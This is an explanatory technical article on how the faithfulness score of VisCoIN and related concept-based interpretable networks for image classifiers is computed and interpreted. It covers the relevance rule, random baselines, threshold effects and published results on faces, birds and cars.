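# Faithfulness and consistency metrics for concept-based explanations of vision classifiers

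## Learned concepts and how a generator makes them visible

Faithfulness and consistency are two scores for judging concept-based explanations of image classifiers. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. A concept-based explanation of a prediction shows how much each visual property, such as a bird's red eye or a car's silver front, contributed to it. The two scores concern concepts that a network has learned without labels, so at first nobody knows which property each concept responds to. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) proposed both scores in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, along with VisCoIN ("visualizable concept-based interpretable network"), a system that joins a classifier to an image generator.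 The generator redraws a picture with one concept turned up or off, so a person can see what the concept does.

### From heat maps to concepts

The more familiar kind of explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel according to its importance for the prediction. *CRAFT* (2022) and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) both criticise such maps for showing where the network found something but not what it found. For example, a bright patch over a bird's head doesn't show whether the colour of the eye, the shape of the beak or the sheen of the feathers influenced the prediction. A heat map also covers only one picture. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) contrasts this with the link between a concept and a network's internal features, which is the same for every picture.

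Some evidence suggests that heat maps mislead the people who use them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at two types of saliency map and judged whether the picture or its caption had influenced a network more. The experimenters knew the approximate answer from the way they had trained the networks. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The experiment was small and covered only three object classes, so it doesn't discredit heat maps in general, but it shows that a map can look informative while giving its reader almost no information. Heat maps can also be combined with learned concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) learns concepts without manual labels and then draws a heat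 map for each one.

Concepts can come from several sources. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the user supplies example images of a concept and measures how sensitive the prediction is to it. Concept bottleneck models need people to mark which concepts are present in every training image. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), who fit such bottlenecks to image generators in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, count this labelling among the obstacles to using them at scale. Language models can write the list of concepts instead, but Parekh and colleagues point out that the list may then include concepts no picture can show, such as "loyal" for the class "dog".

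Unsupervised systems learn concepts without being given a list of them. The network learns a concept dictionary Φ, which is a set of K functions φ_1 to φ_K. The activation φ_k(x) measures how strongly concept k responds to image x. Training places general constraints on these functions, for example that only a few respond to any one image, but doesn't specify what they should respond to. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that treats each concept as a random variable with the values on and off.

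Without labels, concept 37 is at first only a number, and someone has to look at a picture of it and name it. The name is a guess and invites confirmation bias, a danger that *CRAFT* raises about heat maps. The picture therefore needs to be tested, because the name "red eye" may fit it perfectly even if the classifier makes little use of the concept, or if the concept enlarges the eye in one image and darkens the wings in the next.

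### FLINT and FLAEM

The points of comparison for VisCoIN are two earlier systems, FLINT and FLAEM. FLINT, introduced in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020), uses a shallow network to compute concept activations from a classifier's hidden layers and a linear layer to predict the class from those activations. FLAEM, introduced in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021), attaches a concept encoder to an ordinary classifier and trains the two together. Both systems include a decoder, a network that rebuilds the image from the concept activations, and train it to keep the squared pixel difference between the original and rebuilt images small. This is meant to force the concepts to hold information about the image. The decoder is not a generative model trained to produce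 realistic images in its own right, and neither system uses it to show anyone what a concept means.

For that purpose, FLAEM displays the images in the data set that activate the concept most. These images tend to share many features. Three photographs of one species share an eye colour, a plumage and perhaps a posture, and the concept may respond to any of these. FLINT starts from the same kind of image but adds activation maximisation, in which an optimiser alters the pixels of a faint copy of the image until the concept responds as strongly as possible. This works quite well on small pictures. In a survey of 20 people about concepts learned from simple drawings, 77.5% of the answers agreed with the researchers' descriptions of the concepts, and 83.7% rejected descriptions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. On large photographs, however, the procedure produces unnatural images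 full of repeated patterns, in which Parekh and colleagues find it hard to recognise even a concept as simple as a yellow head.

A further limit of the survey is that it tested whether a description fits a picture, not whether the classifier depends on what the picture shows. Parekh and colleagues left that question open in the FLINT paper, noting that the classifier and the network that explains it share their hidden layers but differ in their last part, so the explaining network is not guaranteed to be completely faithful to the classifier.

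### The parts of VisCoIN

VisCoIN begins with a pretrained classifier f. In the main experiments, f is a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, which Parekh and colleagues trained on each data set and then froze. A small trainable network computes the dictionary Φ from the outputs of f at three depths. Each activation φ_k(x) is a 3 × 3 map of non-negative numbers.

The prediction layer reduces each map to its largest entry, an operation known as max pooling, and passes the K results through one linear layer. A softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities:

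g(x) = softmax(Wᵀ pool(Φ(x)))

Here W holds one weight for each pair of concept and class. The interpretable network g is the whole path from image to prediction. It is a different predictor from f, although it uses f's features and is trained to match f's output.

A second path leads from the activations back to an image. The generator G is StyleGAN2-ADA, a generative adversarial network, which learned to produce realistic images in competition with a second network that tells its output from real photographs. Such a generator draws an image from a latent vector, a list of numbers, and small movements in the space of these vectors change the image gradually. The translator Ω converts concept activations into a latent vector w, and the generator draws the reconstruction x̃:

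x̃ = G(w), where w = Ω(Φ(x))

Ω consists of linear layers, so scaling one concept's activation moves the latent vector along a straight line. Using the activations themselves as the latent vector would remove the need for Ω, but the number of concepts would then have to equal the dimension of the latent space. Parekh and colleagues tried this on the bird data and got worse reconstructions and activations that were no longer sparse.

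At a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels, StyleGAN2-ADA takes 14 vectors, which control features from the coarsest to the finest. A dictionary that also had to serve for classification proved too small to reconstruct images well, so the designers added a supporting representation, Φ′. It is computed from the same hidden layers as Φ but is not used in the prediction. Φ′ sets the first three and the last two vectors, and Φ sets the nine in between, where the designers expected most of the features relevant to classification to lie. According to the project page by Parekh and colleagues, Φ′ keeps its values when a concept changes, so editing a concept cannot change the part of a redrawn image's appearance that comes from Φ′.

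### What the training rewards

During training f and G stay fixed, and only the concept network, the linear layer and the translator learn. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the sum of three groups of terms:

L_of = α · CE(g(x), f(x))

L_rec = ‖x̃ − x‖₂² + ‖x̃ − x‖₁ + β · LPIPS(x̃, x) + γ · CE(f(x̃), f(x))

L_reg = ‖w − w̄‖₂² + δ · ‖Φ(x)‖₁ + L_orth

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as one set of class probabilities departs from another, so L_of trains g to agree with f. Because the target is f's output rather than the true label, training can include unlabeled images generated by G, which make up half of every batch.

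L_rec penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original. Its first two terms compare pixels. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and it matters more here than pixel error because a person has to recognise the original in the reconstruction. The last term penalises reconstructions that f classifies differently from the original, and its weight γ also strongly affects the faithfulness score.

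In L_reg, the first term keeps the latent vector near the generator's average w̄, where its images are most reliable. The δ term pushes activations towards zero, so that only a few concepts are active for any given image. L_orth makes different concepts use different features; without it, Parekh and colleagues more often found that several concepts captured the same property of a class. They set α to 0.5 and β to 3 throughout, but varied γ (0.2 for faces, 0.1 for birds, 0.05 for cars) and δ (2 for faces, 0.2 for birds and cars).

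The loss has no term that rewards a concept for having a meaning a person could name, and none that compares images in which a concept's activation has been increased. The hope is that sparse activations, good reconstruction and correct prediction will together produce concepts with such meanings, but this has to be checked after training.

### Relevance

To explain a prediction one has to know which concepts contributed to it. Let ĉ be the class that g predicts for x. Concept k's contribution to the score of that class is its pooled activation times its weight, and the relevance r_k(x) is this contribution divided by the largest one in absolute value:

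a_k(x) = pool(φ_k(x)) · W_{k,ĉ}

r_k(x) = a_k(x) / max_l |a_l(x)|

Relevance always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose three concepts have pooled activations of 2, 0.5 and 3, and weights of 1.5, 2 and −0.4. Their contributions are 3, 1 and −1.2, and their relevances are 1, 0.33 and −0.4. The third concept is the most active but counts against the predicted class.

A similar figure describes a whole class. The class average r_{k,c} is the mean of r_k(x) over the images that g assigns to class c:

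r_{k,c} = E[ r_k(x) | g(x) = c ]

Both formulas come from FLINT, and VisCoIN uses them almost unchanged. Neither requires a generator. Because g is linear in the pooled activations, they divide up the class score exactly.

Relevance has three limitations. It is scaled within each image, so some concept always reaches 1 or −1, however small all the contributions are. It also depends only on the predicted class, whereas softmax depends on the differences between classes. A concept that added the same amount to every class's score could therefore have a relevance of 1 without affecting the probabilities. Finally, a high relevance reflects the weights of g and doesn't show what the concept responds to in the image.

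### Picturing a concept

To see that, one takes an image for which the concept is relevant, multiplies φ_k(x) by some factor, leaves every other activation as it was, and lets the generator draw the result. A factor of 1 gives the reconstruction x̃ and a factor of 0 removes the concept. The comparison is between the altered drawing and x̃, not the original photograph, since the reconstruction already differs from the photograph in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Very large factors push the latent vector far from the average and make the drawing unreliable. Parekh and colleagues judged by eye that factors up to 3 or 4 gave dependable changes. (The consistency test turns concepts up in a slightly different way, by multiplying the highest activation observed, and the factor there is the separation strength.)

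Their example from the bird data is a concept with high relevance for the bronzed cowbird, a species with a red eye. They took the cowbird training images that activated the concept most and redrew them with the activation multiplied by 4. The red eye grew larger, so they named the concept "Red-eye". They named other concepts the same way, including "Blue upperparts", "Makeup" and "Black radiator grille".

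VisCoIN's images look more natural than FLINT's. Parekh and colleagues compared 1,200 images from each system with real images using FID, which measures the distance between two collections of images, so lower is better. VisCoIN scored 11.71 on birds against 26.55 for FLINT, and 8 on cars against 45.72. But a concept can be hard to name even when its images look natural. One concept learned from faces made both a squint and a beard more pronounced, and the designers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that learned concepts match human ones. The method does give viewers a better chance of noticing a mismatch. If the generator cannot draw a feature, however, a concept that encodes that feature will be hard to visualize.

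### Data sets and comparisons

The main experiments use three photo datasets. CelebA-HQ contains faces, which the classifier sorts into young and old. CUB-200 covers 200 bird species and Stanford Cars covers 196 car models, and the classes in both often differ only in small details. The dictionary has 64 concepts for the faces and 256 for each of the other two datasets. Parekh and colleagues considered the 312 attributes that human annotators have marked in the bird images when they chose 256, and they saw little improvement in reconstruction from increasing the number to 512.

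The table gives the share of test images that each system classifies correctly, in per cent, as they measured it.

| Data set | Classes | Concepts K | Classifier f | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 2 | 64 | 87.71 | 87.71 | 87.25 | 88.18 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 256 | 80.56 | 79.44 | 77.2 | 51.76 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 256 | 82.28 | 79.89 | 75.95 | 50.02 |

VisCoIN's concepts reduce accuracy only slightly, by at most 2.4 percentage points. The comparison with FLINT is reasonably fair, since Parekh and colleagues gave both methods the same frozen f, hidden layers and number of concepts. FLAEM was harder to fit into their set-up, and they ran it mostly with its default settings. Its 51.76% on birds may understate how accurate it can be, since Sarkar and colleagues themselves report 61.49% from unsupervised concepts alone, although with a different backbone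 and a different edition of the data.

VisCoIN's reconstructions are also closer to the originals by LPIPS on all three data sets, although FLINT has the smaller pixel error. But a system could classify and reconstruct images well and still have concepts that explain nothing. An evaluation should therefore also test whether the prediction depends on information in the high-relevance concepts, and whether increasing a given concept makes the same recognisable change across images.

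## Faithfulness: removing the relevant concepts and measuring the change in output

To test whether a prediction depends on a feature, researchers can remove the feature and run the classifier again. For a heat map, they set the most important pixels to zero and measure how far the class probability falls. A learned concept is harder to remove because no set of pixels corresponds to it exactly. The activation of a "red eye" concept, for example, is a small grid of numbers inside the network. VisCoIN's generator, however, can draw an image from altered activations, so Parekh and colleagues set the activations of the relevant concepts to zero, redraw the image and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. This fall is the faithfulness score for the image, written FF_x.

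### Computing the score

The computation starts with an ordinary prediction, in which g assigns a test image x to a class ĉ and each concept receives its relevance r_k(x) for that class. The experimenter chooses a relevance threshold τ between 0 and 1 and removes every concept whose relevance exceeds it:

φ_k(x) → 0 for every k with r_k(x) > τ

All other activations keep their values. If Φ_rem(x) stands for the altered set, the translator Ω and the generator G draw a second image from it, alongside the reconstruction x̃:

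x_rem = G(Ω(Φ_rem(x)))

Both images go back into g as if they were new photographs. The score is the difference between the probabilities that g gives to ĉ:

FF_x = g(x̃)_ĉ − g(x_rem)_ĉ

The comparison starts from the reconstruction x̃ rather than the photograph, as it does when visualizing a concept. But the class ĉ comes from the photograph and stays fixed, even if g would assign x̃ to another class. The rule removes all relevant concepts at once, so FF_x evaluates the set as a whole rather than each concept separately.

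The score is positive if ĉ became less probable after the removal and negative if it became more probable. It can't exceed g(x̃)_ĉ, since a probability can't fall below zero. If g assigns ĉ a very low probability on the reconstruction, FF_x will therefore be close to zero whatever the concepts contain.

To summarize FF_x for a data set, Parekh and colleagues report its median over 1,000 random test images. A positive median means that removing the relevant concepts lowered the probability of the predicted class for at least half of those images.

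### An example with four concepts

Suppose a dictionary has four concepts, which contribute 3.0, 0.9, 0.45 and −0.9 to the score of the predicted class. Each concept's relevance is its contribution divided by the largest contribution, and a relevance threshold of 0.2 determines which concepts are removed.

| Concept | Contribution | Relevance | At τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 | removed |
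| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | removed |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | kept |
| 4 | −0.9 | −0.3 | kept |

Concept 4 matters as much as concept 2 in absolute terms, but it counts against the class, so the rule leaves it alone.

In a hypothetical example, g gives the class a probability of 0.90 on the photograph, 0.80 on the reconstruction and 0.55 on the image redrawn without concepts 1 and 2. Then FF_x = 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The score doesn't include the 0.10 drop from the photograph to the reconstruction.

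If g instead gives the redrawn image 0.78, FF_x is only 0.02. Removing concepts 1 and 2 has barely changed the prediction, although they supply nearly all of the positive contributions. With 0.84 the score would be −0.04, which could happen if the generator also changed another part of the image and made it look more typical of the class.

### Why the removal goes through the image

Setting the concepts to zero inside the linear layer would be much easier than drawing, but the result would be known in advance. The score of the predicted class is the sum of the contributions (leaving aside any constant term), so deleting some of them lowers it by exactly their total. In the example, the score would drop by 3.9 (3.0 plus 0.9), from 3.45 to −0.45. Every concept above a positive threshold has a positive contribution, so the score must always fall, and a dictionary of meaningless concepts would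 pass this test as easily as a good one. The probability is slightly less predictable because the removal also changes the scores of the other classes, but these changes also follow from the activations and weights alone.

In *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023) consider a faithfulness score much less significant for networks whose interpretable part produces the final prediction, because the design already guarantees that the prediction depends on the components in the explanation. VisCoIN is a network of this kind. Its faithfulness score is informative only because it tests whether the concepts carry visual information that the classifier uses, which the design does not guarantee.

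The network recomputes the concept activations from x_rem. If the regenerated bird still has its red eye, the red-eye concept will activate again and the class score will recover. The probability falls only if setting the concepts to zero changes image features that g uses to recognise ĉ. The removal also leaves the supporting representation Φ′ unchanged. Φ′ still sets five of the generator's 14 latent vectors, so any class information it carries will survive and keep FF_x down.

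Other recent removal tests involve no drawing. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) describes a system for explaining CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its test subtracts the contributions of the concepts that add most to the match score between an image and a class, then reports the expected drop in that score. By arithmetic, this drop equals the average total of the subtracted contributions. It is a useful measure of how much of the score a few concepts account for, but it does not independently check that those concepts correspond to anything in the image.

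*FACE* (2025), a method for extracting concepts from a trained network, comes with a test called Concept Deletion. The experimenter progressively removes the most important concepts from the network's latent representation and plots the accuracy. The score is the area over the curve, so a steep early drop counts as high faithfulness. A companion test, Concept Insertion, starts from a blank representation and measures how quickly accuracy returns as the important concepts are added back. These tests track the effect of many removals of increasing size, whereas FF_x compares a single pair of images. However, they don't show whether the removed information is visible.

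*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) has the closest parallel to FF_x. It uses an image-to-image model to erase a concept from real images of a class, then measures the drop in the classifier's probability. However, it uses this drop to evaluate the eraser rather than the explanation. The erasure counts as successful if the probability falls more where the concept's measured importance also changes more. A low FF_x in VisCoIN is ambiguous in the same way, because the classifier may not need the information in the concepts, or the generator may have failed to remove it from the image.

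### The origin of the score in audio

VisCoIN's score adapts one that Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, devised for sound classifiers. Their system explains a prediction by playing back the parts of a recording that were most relevant to it. It works on a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and relies on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the spectrogram X as a product of two matrices:

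X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a sound pattern, or component, and the matching row of H records when the pattern occurs and how strongly. The researchers learned W in advance and kept it fixed. They then trained a small network to compute H from the hidden layers of the sound classifier f, and a linear layer to approximate f's output from the pooled values of H. A component's relevance is computed with the same formula as in VisCoIN.

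To remove a component, one first works out its share of the recording. In every cell of the grid, the component's part of the product WH, divided by the whole product, gives a fraction, and multiplying X by this fraction gives the component's own spectrogram X_k. Subtracting the spectrograms of all components with relevance above τ leaves

X₂ = X − Σ X_k

The last step turns X₂ back into a waveform x₂, with timing information (the phase) taken from the original recording. For a predicted class c, the score is

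FF_x = f(x)_c − f(x₂)_c

In one example, they mixed a barking dog with a crying baby, and the classifier predicted "dog". When played by themselves, the relevant components contained almost only the dog, with a faint trace of the baby near the end. Subtracting these components should therefore leave mostly the baby.

This procedure suits audio because overlapping sounds can be treated, roughly, as a sum. But removing a feature from a photograph, such as a bird's red eye, requires putting something else in its place, which VisCoIN does with its generator.

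*Listen to Interpret*, the audio version, compares the output of f, the classifier being explained, on the edited sound with its output on the original recording. VisCoIN instead compares the outputs of g on two generated images, so its FF_x is direct evidence about g and only indirect evidence about f.

The main audio results come from ESC-50, which has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes such as animal noises and street sounds. With 100 components and a threshold of 0.1, the median FF_x was 0.113. It fell to 0.002 at a threshold of 0.9, which leaves very few components to remove. Removing components at random gave less than 0.0001. The medians were clearly positive for most classes on recordings from noise sensors in New York and, in the 2023 paper, on music with 20 instruments. Random removal again had almost no effect.

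These falls are modest, and the median conceals how much they vary. *Listen to Interpret* gives two reasons for choosing the median, which extreme values affect much less than the mean. First, subtracting components can leave artefacts in the sound, and the classifier may respond to these unpredictably. Second, the network that computes the relevances may approximate the classifier poorly on a particular clip, so removing the "relevant" components can raise the probability. The second problem was common enough to matter, since on ESC-50 the network's top class matched the classifier's on only 65.7% of clips.

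### The random baseline

Setting any 30 concepts to zero alters the image, and a classifier might lose confidence in any altered image, so a fall in probability alone is weak evidence that the removed concepts were relevant. Parekh and colleagues therefore repeat the test with randomly chosen concepts, removing as many at each threshold τ as the relevance rule would. If relevance identifies the concepts that matter, removing the relevant concepts should lower the probability much more than removing random ones.

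The difficulty of this comparison depends on how often the random selection includes relevant concepts. In the bird data, an average of 27.1 of VisCoIN's 256 concepts have a class-average relevance above 0.2. A random draw of 27 from all 256 would include about three of them. In the audio work, Parekh and colleagues drew only from components below the threshold, so there was no overlap.

In a model that uses few concepts for each prediction, removing random concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that removing the three concepts with the largest contributions cut accuracy to 12.87%, while removing random ones cut it to 47.80%. The paper attributes the second figure to the small set of active concepts, since a random choice from that set has a fair chance of including an important one. This makes random removal a harder baseline to beat than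 it would be with a large dictionary in which most concepts are irrelevant to the image.

VisCoIN's random baseline removes the same number of concepts but does not match their activation strength. A concept needs a fairly strong activation to have high relevance, whereas a random selection will include many concepts that were already weak or inactive, and setting those to zero hardly changes the image. Some of the gap between the two results may therefore come from a larger change to the image rather than a better choice of concepts.

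### Results at a threshold of 0.2

The table shows the median FF_x that Parekh and colleagues report at τ = 0.2. The random column shows the results of removing randomly chosen concepts from VisCoIN's dictionary.

| Data set | Random | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.171 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.007 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.146 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.016 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.118 |

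For VisCoIN, removing concepts by the relevance rule produces a clearly larger fall than removing them at random on all three data sets. On birds, the median fall is 14.6 percentage points, against 0.7 for random removal. The falls are larger at a threshold of 0.1 and smaller at 0.4. This is good evidence that the relevant concepts, taken together, contain visual information that g depends on.

It is harder to judge whether 14.6 points is a large drop. Removing roughly 27 concepts takes away much of the evidence for the class, yet for half of the birds the probability falls by no more than this. FF_x is an absolute difference, so the published medians don't distinguish between a fall from 0.95 to 0.80 and one from 0.16 to 0.01. Both score 0.15, although g still assigns the class a high probability in the first case and almost none in the second.

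VisCoIN has no advantage on faces, where it scores 0.171 and FLINT scores 0.201. The figures have no error margins, so it is unclear whether the difference is meaningful. On birds and cars, the older systems score almost zero, and Parekh and colleagues conclude that they are no more faithful there than random removal.

That conclusion needs care, because FLINT's predictions also pass through a linear layer over its concepts and so depend on them by design. Its reconstructions better explain its low score. In a separate experiment on the birds, Parekh and colleagues set all activations to zero and restored the most active concepts in steps, from 2 up to all 256, reconstructing and classifying the image each time. With every concept restored, VisCoIN's g classified 58% of the reconstructed birds correctly, compared with 79.44% of the photographs. FLINT classified 4.5% of its reconstructions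 correctly, compared with 77.2% of the photographs. The average accuracy across all steps, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.407 for VisCoIN and 0.042 for FLINT.

FLINT's classifier can thus rarely identify the birds in the images its decoder reconstructs. The probability of the predicted class is probably already low in most reconstructions, so removing concepts can't lower it much further. A score of 0.002 shows that FLINT's concepts can't be tested well through its decoder, not that they are irrelevant to the prediction.

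An experiment on FashionMNIST, a dataset of simpler pictures, supports this reading. Its small greyscale images of clothes and shoes can be redrawn quite well by an ordinary decoder. Parekh and colleagues gave VisCoIN a different generator for this dataset, a β-VAE (a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and redraws them), and a dictionary of 25 concepts. With decoders of similar quality, VisCoIN and FLINT were about equally faithful, scoring 0.693 and 0.688 at τ = 0.2.

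### How training and architecture change the score

Parekh and colleagues also varied parts of VisCoIN and measured faithfulness again at the same threshold. Each row of the table differs from the main set-up in one way.

| Data set | Change | Median FF_x |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | none | 0.146 |
| Birds | γ = 0 instead of 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Birds | γ = 0.2 | 0.236 |
| Birds | γ = 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Birds | g trained on true labels | 0.076 |
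| Birds | ResNet101 as classifier f | 0.202 |
| Birds | ViT-B/16 as classifier f | 0.081 |
| Faces | none | 0.171 |
| Faces | ProgressiveGAN as generator | 0.37 |

The largest effect comes from γ, the weight on the training term that pushes f to classify the reconstruction like the original. Without this term, the score on birds drops to 0.001, no better than FLINT's, even though the reconstructions are slightly closer to the originals (an LPIPS distance of 0.52 instead of 0.545). So a good generator and a close visual match aren't enough for a high faithfulness score. The reconstructions must also contain the details the network uses to recognise the class, which VisCoIN's training term rewards directly.

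Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases faithfulness by more than half but makes the reconstructions noticeably worse, with an LPIPS of 0.607. Parekh and colleagues suspect that a high γ leads the system to add spurious features that the classifier picks up, so the reconstruction is classified correctly without looking much like the original. They kept γ at 0.1 for the published score because people need to recognise the original bird in the reconstruction.

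Faithfulness also depends on the training target. When g learned from the true labels instead of f's output, its accuracy hardly changed (78.89% against 79.44%), but faithfulness fell by about half. A likely reason is that generated images have no true labels, so g could learn only from photographs, whereas in the main set-up it learns from both. The faithfulness test uses only generated images.

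Replacing the classifier f with ResNet101, a deeper version of ResNet50, raised the score to 0.202 without changing g's accuracy. Parekh and colleagues attribute the improvement to better hidden features. The score fell to 0.081 with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes the image as a sequence of patches, even though g's accuracy of 85.86% was the highest in any bird experiment. The concept network received only the transformer's final layer in that experiment, and Parekh and colleagues expect that access to more layers would help.

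ProgressiveGAN, an older image generator, gave the highest score on faces. It more than doubled faithfulness while accuracy stayed almost the same. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to its images changing more for a given change in the activations. The score may also be higher because they use the supporting representation Φ′ only with StyleGAN, so with ProgressiveGAN the whole image depends on the concepts. They still preferred StyleGAN2-ADA, whose reconstructions look more like the original faces. In their example from ProgressiveGAN, a single concept controlled both a smile and long hair.

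## The relevance threshold: which concepts count as relevant

VisCoIN's faithfulness score of 0.146 on birds was measured at a relevance threshold of τ = 0.2. The threshold determines how many concepts the test removes, so it strongly affects the score. On the face data, which system scores highest also depends on the threshold.

### A cut relative to the strongest concept

Relevance is scaled to the largest contribution in the same image, so a threshold of 0.2 removes every concept whose positive contribution is more than a fifth of that largest value. If all the contributions were ten times smaller, the rule would remove the same concepts.

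In the earlier example, four concepts contributed 3.0, 0.9, 0.45 and −0.9, which gave relevances of 1, 0.3, 0.15 and −0.3. The table shows the effect of applying three different thresholds to these relevances.

| τ | Concepts removed | Total contribution removed | Share of all positive contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 4.35 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 3.9 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3.0 | 69% |

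The selection changes only when τ crosses a concept's relevance, so here a threshold of 0.16 would select the same concepts as one of 0.29.

No positive threshold removes concept 4. This suits the test, since removing evidence against the class should raise the class's probability and offset part of the drop caused by removing supporting concepts. But concept 4 can still affect which concepts are removed, through the division used to compute relevance. If it contributed −9 instead of −0.9, and g still predicted the class because the other classes scored even lower, the relevances would be 0.33, 0.1, 0.05 and −1. At τ = 0.4 the rule would remove nothing and the score would be zero, although concept 1 supports the class as strongly as before.

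The rule comes from FLINT, but the notation differs. In the FLINT paper, Parekh and colleagues write the cut as 1/τ, with τ above 1, so a higher τ there admits more concepts. (The VisCoIN paper also uses the letter for the part-change threshold, an unrelated setting in one version of the consistency test.)

### Results at three thresholds

Parekh and colleagues report the median FF_x at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

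| Data set | τ | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.254 | 0.091 | 0.03 |
| | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.018 |
| | 0.4 | 0.074 | 0.07 | 0.107 | 0.005 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.034 |
| | 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |
| | 0.4 | 0.044 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.1 | 0.161 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.035 |
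| | 0.2 | 0.118 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| | 0.4 | 0.034 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |

On birds and cars, VisCoIN leads at every threshold. On faces, VisCoIN leads at τ = 0.1, FLINT at 0.2 and FLAEM at 0.4, so publishing results for only one threshold could make any of the three systems look the most faithful. On FashionMNIST's small clothing images, the order stays the same, but VisCoIN's lead over FLINT varies from 0.034 at τ = 0.1 to 0.005 at 0.2 and 0.012 at 0.4.

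FLAEM's scores on faces also don't fall steadily as τ rises. They go from 0.091 up to 0.151 and back down to 0.107. This is odd because the rule removes every concept at 0.1 that it removes at 0.2. Assuming the same test images at both thresholds, the median could be smaller at 0.1 than at 0.2 only if removing the extra concepts raised the predicted class's probability for some faces.

Two mechanisms could produce this. A concept may add to the score for "young" but add more to the score for "old", so removing it makes "young" more likely. Or the decoder, left with very few active concepts, may draw a face that g assigns to the original class, which could easily happen by chance with only two classes. So a lower threshold doesn't guarantee a larger fall.

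The threshold's effect on VisCoIN's margin over random removal also depends on whether the margin is expressed as a difference or a ratio. On birds, the difference falls from 0.217 at τ = 0.1 to 0.043 at τ = 0.4, while the ratio rises from about 7 to about 44. The second ratio is very rough because the random baseline of 0.001 has only one significant digit.

### Equal thresholds remove unequal numbers of concepts

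The same threshold τ can select many concepts in one system and few in another. For the bird data, Parekh and colleagues counted how many concepts per class have a class-average relevance above each of three thresholds.

| Class-average relevance above | VisCoIN | FLINT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 27.1 | 10.2 |

Both dictionaries have 256 concepts, but at a threshold of 0.2 VisCoIN has nearly three times as many relevant ones. This is because FLINT's training loss includes an entropy term that rewards concentrating each image's activation in a few concepts, whereas VisCoIN has only the δ term, which penalises total activation. In the FLINT paper's experiments on simple drawings, Parekh and colleagues found that adding the entropy term reduced the number of relevant concepts by close to one per image. They could have made VisCoIN sparser by raising δ, but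 prioritised good reconstructions. They also warn that too much compression makes concepts harder to interpret and more like class scores.

These counts only approximate what the faithfulness test removes, because the test applies τ to each image and the counts apply it to class averages. Suppose τ is 0.2 and a concept has a relevance of 0.9 in a third of a class's images and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.3, so the count includes it, but the test removes it from only a third of the images. Another concept with a relevance of 0.45 in a third of the images and 0 in the rest averages 0.15, so the count excludes it, although the test removes it just as often.

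The FLINT paper has a measure that comes closer, called conciseness. It counts, for each image, the concepts whose relevance exceeds the cut, and averages the count over the test data:

CNS(x) = number of concepts k with |r_k(x)| > 1/τ

The symbol τ follows the FLINT notation. Because the formula uses an absolute value, the count includes concepts that are evidence against the class. In the four-concept example with a threshold of 0.2, conciseness is 3, but the faithfulness test removes two concepts. Without the absolute value, the formula would give the number of concepts removed. Parekh and colleagues used conciseness to compare FLINT with SENN, an earlier network that also learns its own concepts. At low thresholds, most of SENN's concepts counted as relevant, while FLINT's explanations stayed much shorter.

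The published figures allow a rough check of whether VisCoIN leads on birds only because the test removes more of its concepts. VisCoIN's count of removed concepts at τ = 0.4 must lie between 6.1 and 27.1, so it is probably closer than 27.1 to FLINT's count of 10.2 at τ = 0.2. At these thresholds, VisCoIN scores 0.044 and FLINT scores 0.002, so VisCoIN still leads, but by about 4 percentage points instead of 14. FLINT's score is also low because its decoder rarely produces a recognisable bird. The scores are much closer on faces, but Parekh and colleagues give no such counts for them, so it isn't possible to tell how far the number of concepts removed explains the changes in which method leads.

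The example pictures in the VisCoIN paper show concepts with a class-average relevance above 0.5, and a bird class has about six of these. The score of 0.146 at τ = 0.2 covers those six and roughly twenty weaker concepts, so it includes many more concepts than a person sees in the pictures. The closest published score for the stronger concepts alone is 0.044, at τ = 0.4.

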